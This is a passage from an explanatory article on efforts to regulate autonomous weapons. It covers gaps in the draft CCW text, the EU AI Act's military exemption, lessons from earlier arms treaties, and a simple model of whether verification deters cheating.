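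Supporters mostly want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate this. The Red Cross also wanted negotiations to start at once, and its delegate told the September meeting that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". The Red Cross regretted the November outcome. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, the latter partly because police forces might adopt them.

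Singapore raised the best objection to moving fast. It also wants binding rules, but its delegate argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states that make and use these weapons stayed out. Austria answered that another round of discussion wouldn't resolve what ten years of discussion had left open. Both are probably right, which is why campaigners have started to look at the General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote.

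### What the text leaves out

Even if the September text became binding, it would not cover the Gospel, Lavender or Maven, because these systems recommend targets but don't engage them, which puts them outside its definition. Existing general law would still govern the best-documented disputes about AI in war, those over Gaza and Minab.

The text also does little to reduce secrecy over weapons reviews, and Ireland regretted that the group had dropped a requirement for new reviews after a weapon is modified. That is a large omission for software that changes every few weeks, and France and the United States both said the issue still needed work. India suggested that the expert group could host discussions of how states are applying the agreed elements at home. Participation would be voluntary, but a government that described its review process in public would at least let others compare that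 description with its conduct.

The text also doesn't provide for anyone to investigate a suspected breach. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission has existed since 1991 under Additional Protocol I, but it can investigate only with the consent of the states involved. It has carried out one inquiry, into an explosion in eastern Ukraine in 2017. Russia withdrew its standing consent two years later, and the United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol. None of these four countries belongs to the International Criminal Court either. The UN can appoint investigators, as it did for Iran, but it can't make a military hand over its logs.

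The text also leaves out transfers. Armenia said on 3 September that it would have liked the text to address the risk of autonomous weapons being diverted to others. The Red Cross warns that armed groups and criminals may acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, limits exports of some conventional arms, but it is organised around equipment such as combat aircraft and missiles. An autonomous mode might reach an armed group as a file loaded on to a commercial drone. The United States and Russia are also not parties to the treaty.

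### European law and voluntary promises

The European Union's AI Act requires logs, documentation and human oversight for high-risk AI, but Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a firm that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force must make the police version comply. A regulator could therefore learn something about the product, but nothing about how the army used it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence.

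Voluntary declarations cover military AI, including decision support. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states promise legal reviews, testing, and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit, but the declaration gives other countries no right to see any of this.

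Support for such statements also seems fragile. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China were among those that did not sign. The two texts differed, so the lower number doesn't prove that governments care less. But a new administration can ignore these statements without notice, so they do little to reassure rivals.

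### How three other treaties have fared

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the usual example of the danger of rules without inspections. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspection body. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

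In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the dispute lasted until President Boris Yeltsin admitted military responsibility in 1992. By then defectors had revealed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. States later spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing defence and commercial secrets. Inspecting autonomous weapons raises the same concerns.

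The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has done much better. Its parties must destroy their stockpiles and report on them each year, and they have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines. They can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but they don't appear to have ever done so. Campaigners do much of the monitoring, and publish a yearly survey of who has used, made or cleared mines. Yemen admitted a violation after reports that its government forces had laid mines in 2011.

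The Mine Ban Treaty came about after parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could agree only to restrict mines in 1996. Canada and like-minded states then negotiated a ban outside the CCW, without Russia, China or the United States. The trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped, even among many states that stayed out of the treaty. But the norm against the mines has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations.

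The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, has no inspections. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China have all joined. There is no confirmed case of an army using such a weapon in battle since then, although China had been marketing one in 1995. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had injured two of its airmen, which China denied. Even if the American account was right, investigators would still have had to show that the laser was designed to blind in order to prove a violation.

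The laser protocol deserves only part of the credit for that restraint, because armies can do without blinding lasers. A soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. An autonomous drone that keeps working through jamming is much harder to replace. Like a landmine, it is cheap and useful to a weak army facing a strong one. But an autonomous attack may look like any other drone strike, whereas a mine stays in the ground, where a campaigner can photograph it. In that respect, autonomous weapons are closer to biological weapons, where a state could hide its violation inside permitted work.

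### Would a cheat expect to lose?

A simple calculation helps show how much verification a rule needs. Suppose a treaty bans autonomous attacks, and a government values a secret autonomous mode at 1 but would lose 4 if other states punished it. The government then expects to gain from cheating only if the chance of punishment is below 1 ÷ 4, or 25%.

Punishment requires three things to go right. Someone has to detect a suspicious attack, then attribute it convincingly to a machine's choice and to the army responsible. After that, other governments have to be willing to act. If detection has a 60% chance, attribution 50% once someone has detected the attack, and willingness 50% once someone has attributed it, the chance of punishment is

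0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

The expected loss is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1, so the government cheats.

These numbers are invented, but changing them shows how verification and enforcement both affect the decision to cheat. Perfect detection would raise the chance of punishment to 25%, the point at which the government is indifferent between cheating and complying. Full verification, which adds perfect attribution, would raise it to 50%. But if other governments were willing to act only 20% of the time, the chance would be 20% even with full verification, and the government would still gain by cheating. If they always punished a proven violation, the original imperfect evidence would be enough to deter cheating, because the chance of punishment would be 30%.

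A rule can deter violations without full verification, though even full verification doesn't guarantee deterrence. Disputed accounts of an attack mostly make it harder to establish who was responsible. Weak institutions mostly make states less willing to act, and this reluctance may be the bigger problem. UN investigators attributed the Minab strike to the United States and called it a war crime, but they had no power to punish anyone for it.

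Repeated cheating is easier to deter than a single violation. Suppose the autonomous mode is worth 1 over a whole war, and each attack has an independent 30% chance of being detected and attributed. After two attacks, the chance that outsiders have proved at least one is 51%. If governments are willing to punish half the time, the chance of punishment is 25.5%, just enough to deter. After ten attacks it is about 49%. It can never exceed 50%, because governments that don't punish the first proven attack may well not punish later ones either.

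The size of the penalty also matters. Russia is already under heavy sanctions, so the penalty from a few more might be much less than 4. If it were 2, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50% to deter Russia. A state fighting for survival might also value the weapon at far more than 1.

### What restrains an army without inspectors

The calculation so far assumes that only foreign punishment restrains a government. Many lawyers and officers would object that most armies come to obey the law through domestic institutions. Soldiers learn the rules in training, and military lawyers apply them when reviewing weapons and planning attacks. Once a treaty becomes part of domestic law, an officer may risk prison for breaking it. The Mine Ban Treaty requires its parties to create such penalties. A national court can also order the army to produce records that a foreign inspector would never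 see.

In the example, the expected foreign penalty was 0.6 and the gain was 1, so domestic restraints would only have to add a penalty of just over 0.4 to make cheating unattractive. That penalty might include the risk of prosecution, or of officers refusing to cooperate. Commanders also have selfish reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, which can hit their own troops. Secret violations need engineers and operators, and a clear ban gives each of them a reason to refuse or to tell someone, which also raises the chance of detection.

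This reply is persuasive for countries with independent courts and a free press, but it has little force for a state like the Soviet Union, whose scientists worked on banned weapons for years before any of them defected. It also depends on institutions that governments can weaken. The Pentagon, for example, has cut the staff who test weapons and investigate civilian harm. And training restrains soldiers who are tempted to break the rules much more than it restrains the people who write them. The Israeli officers who described twenty-second checks said their commanders had approved them.

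Domestic restraints also have to grow with the weapon's military value. If jamming made an autonomous mode worth 3 instead of 1, those restraints would have to rise to at least 2.4, six times their previous level. The countries leaving the Mine Ban Treaty are democracies with working courts, and they decided that the threat from Russia outweighed the norm. But they left openly, after giving the six months' notice the treaty requires. That suggests the treaty still affected their behavior, since a government that took its promises lightly could have laid mines in secret.

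Partial verification is therefore most likely to be enough for rules that require little sacrifice and whose breach leaves evidence outside the violator's control. Under a ban on autonomous attacks, an army would have to give up a lot, and it would control most of the evidence about how its own weapons were used. The Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people would be easier to apply to products, because a company that advertises a drone's ability to pick out a "person" has supplied some of the evidence itself. It would still be hard to enforce in Ukraine, where both sides have strong reasons to attack infantry with drones that resist jamming.

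A ban on giving autonomous weapons to armed groups looks more promising. Most governments, including Russia and the United States, have reason to fear their own enemies getting these weapons. Investigators already trace drone parts from wreckage to suppliers, and an armed group can't keep them away from every crash site. Investigators would sometimes miss software sent separately from the drone. The laser protocol has banned transfers of blinding lasers to armed groups since the 1990s, so the experts who meet in 2027 could start from language that the major powers have already accepted.
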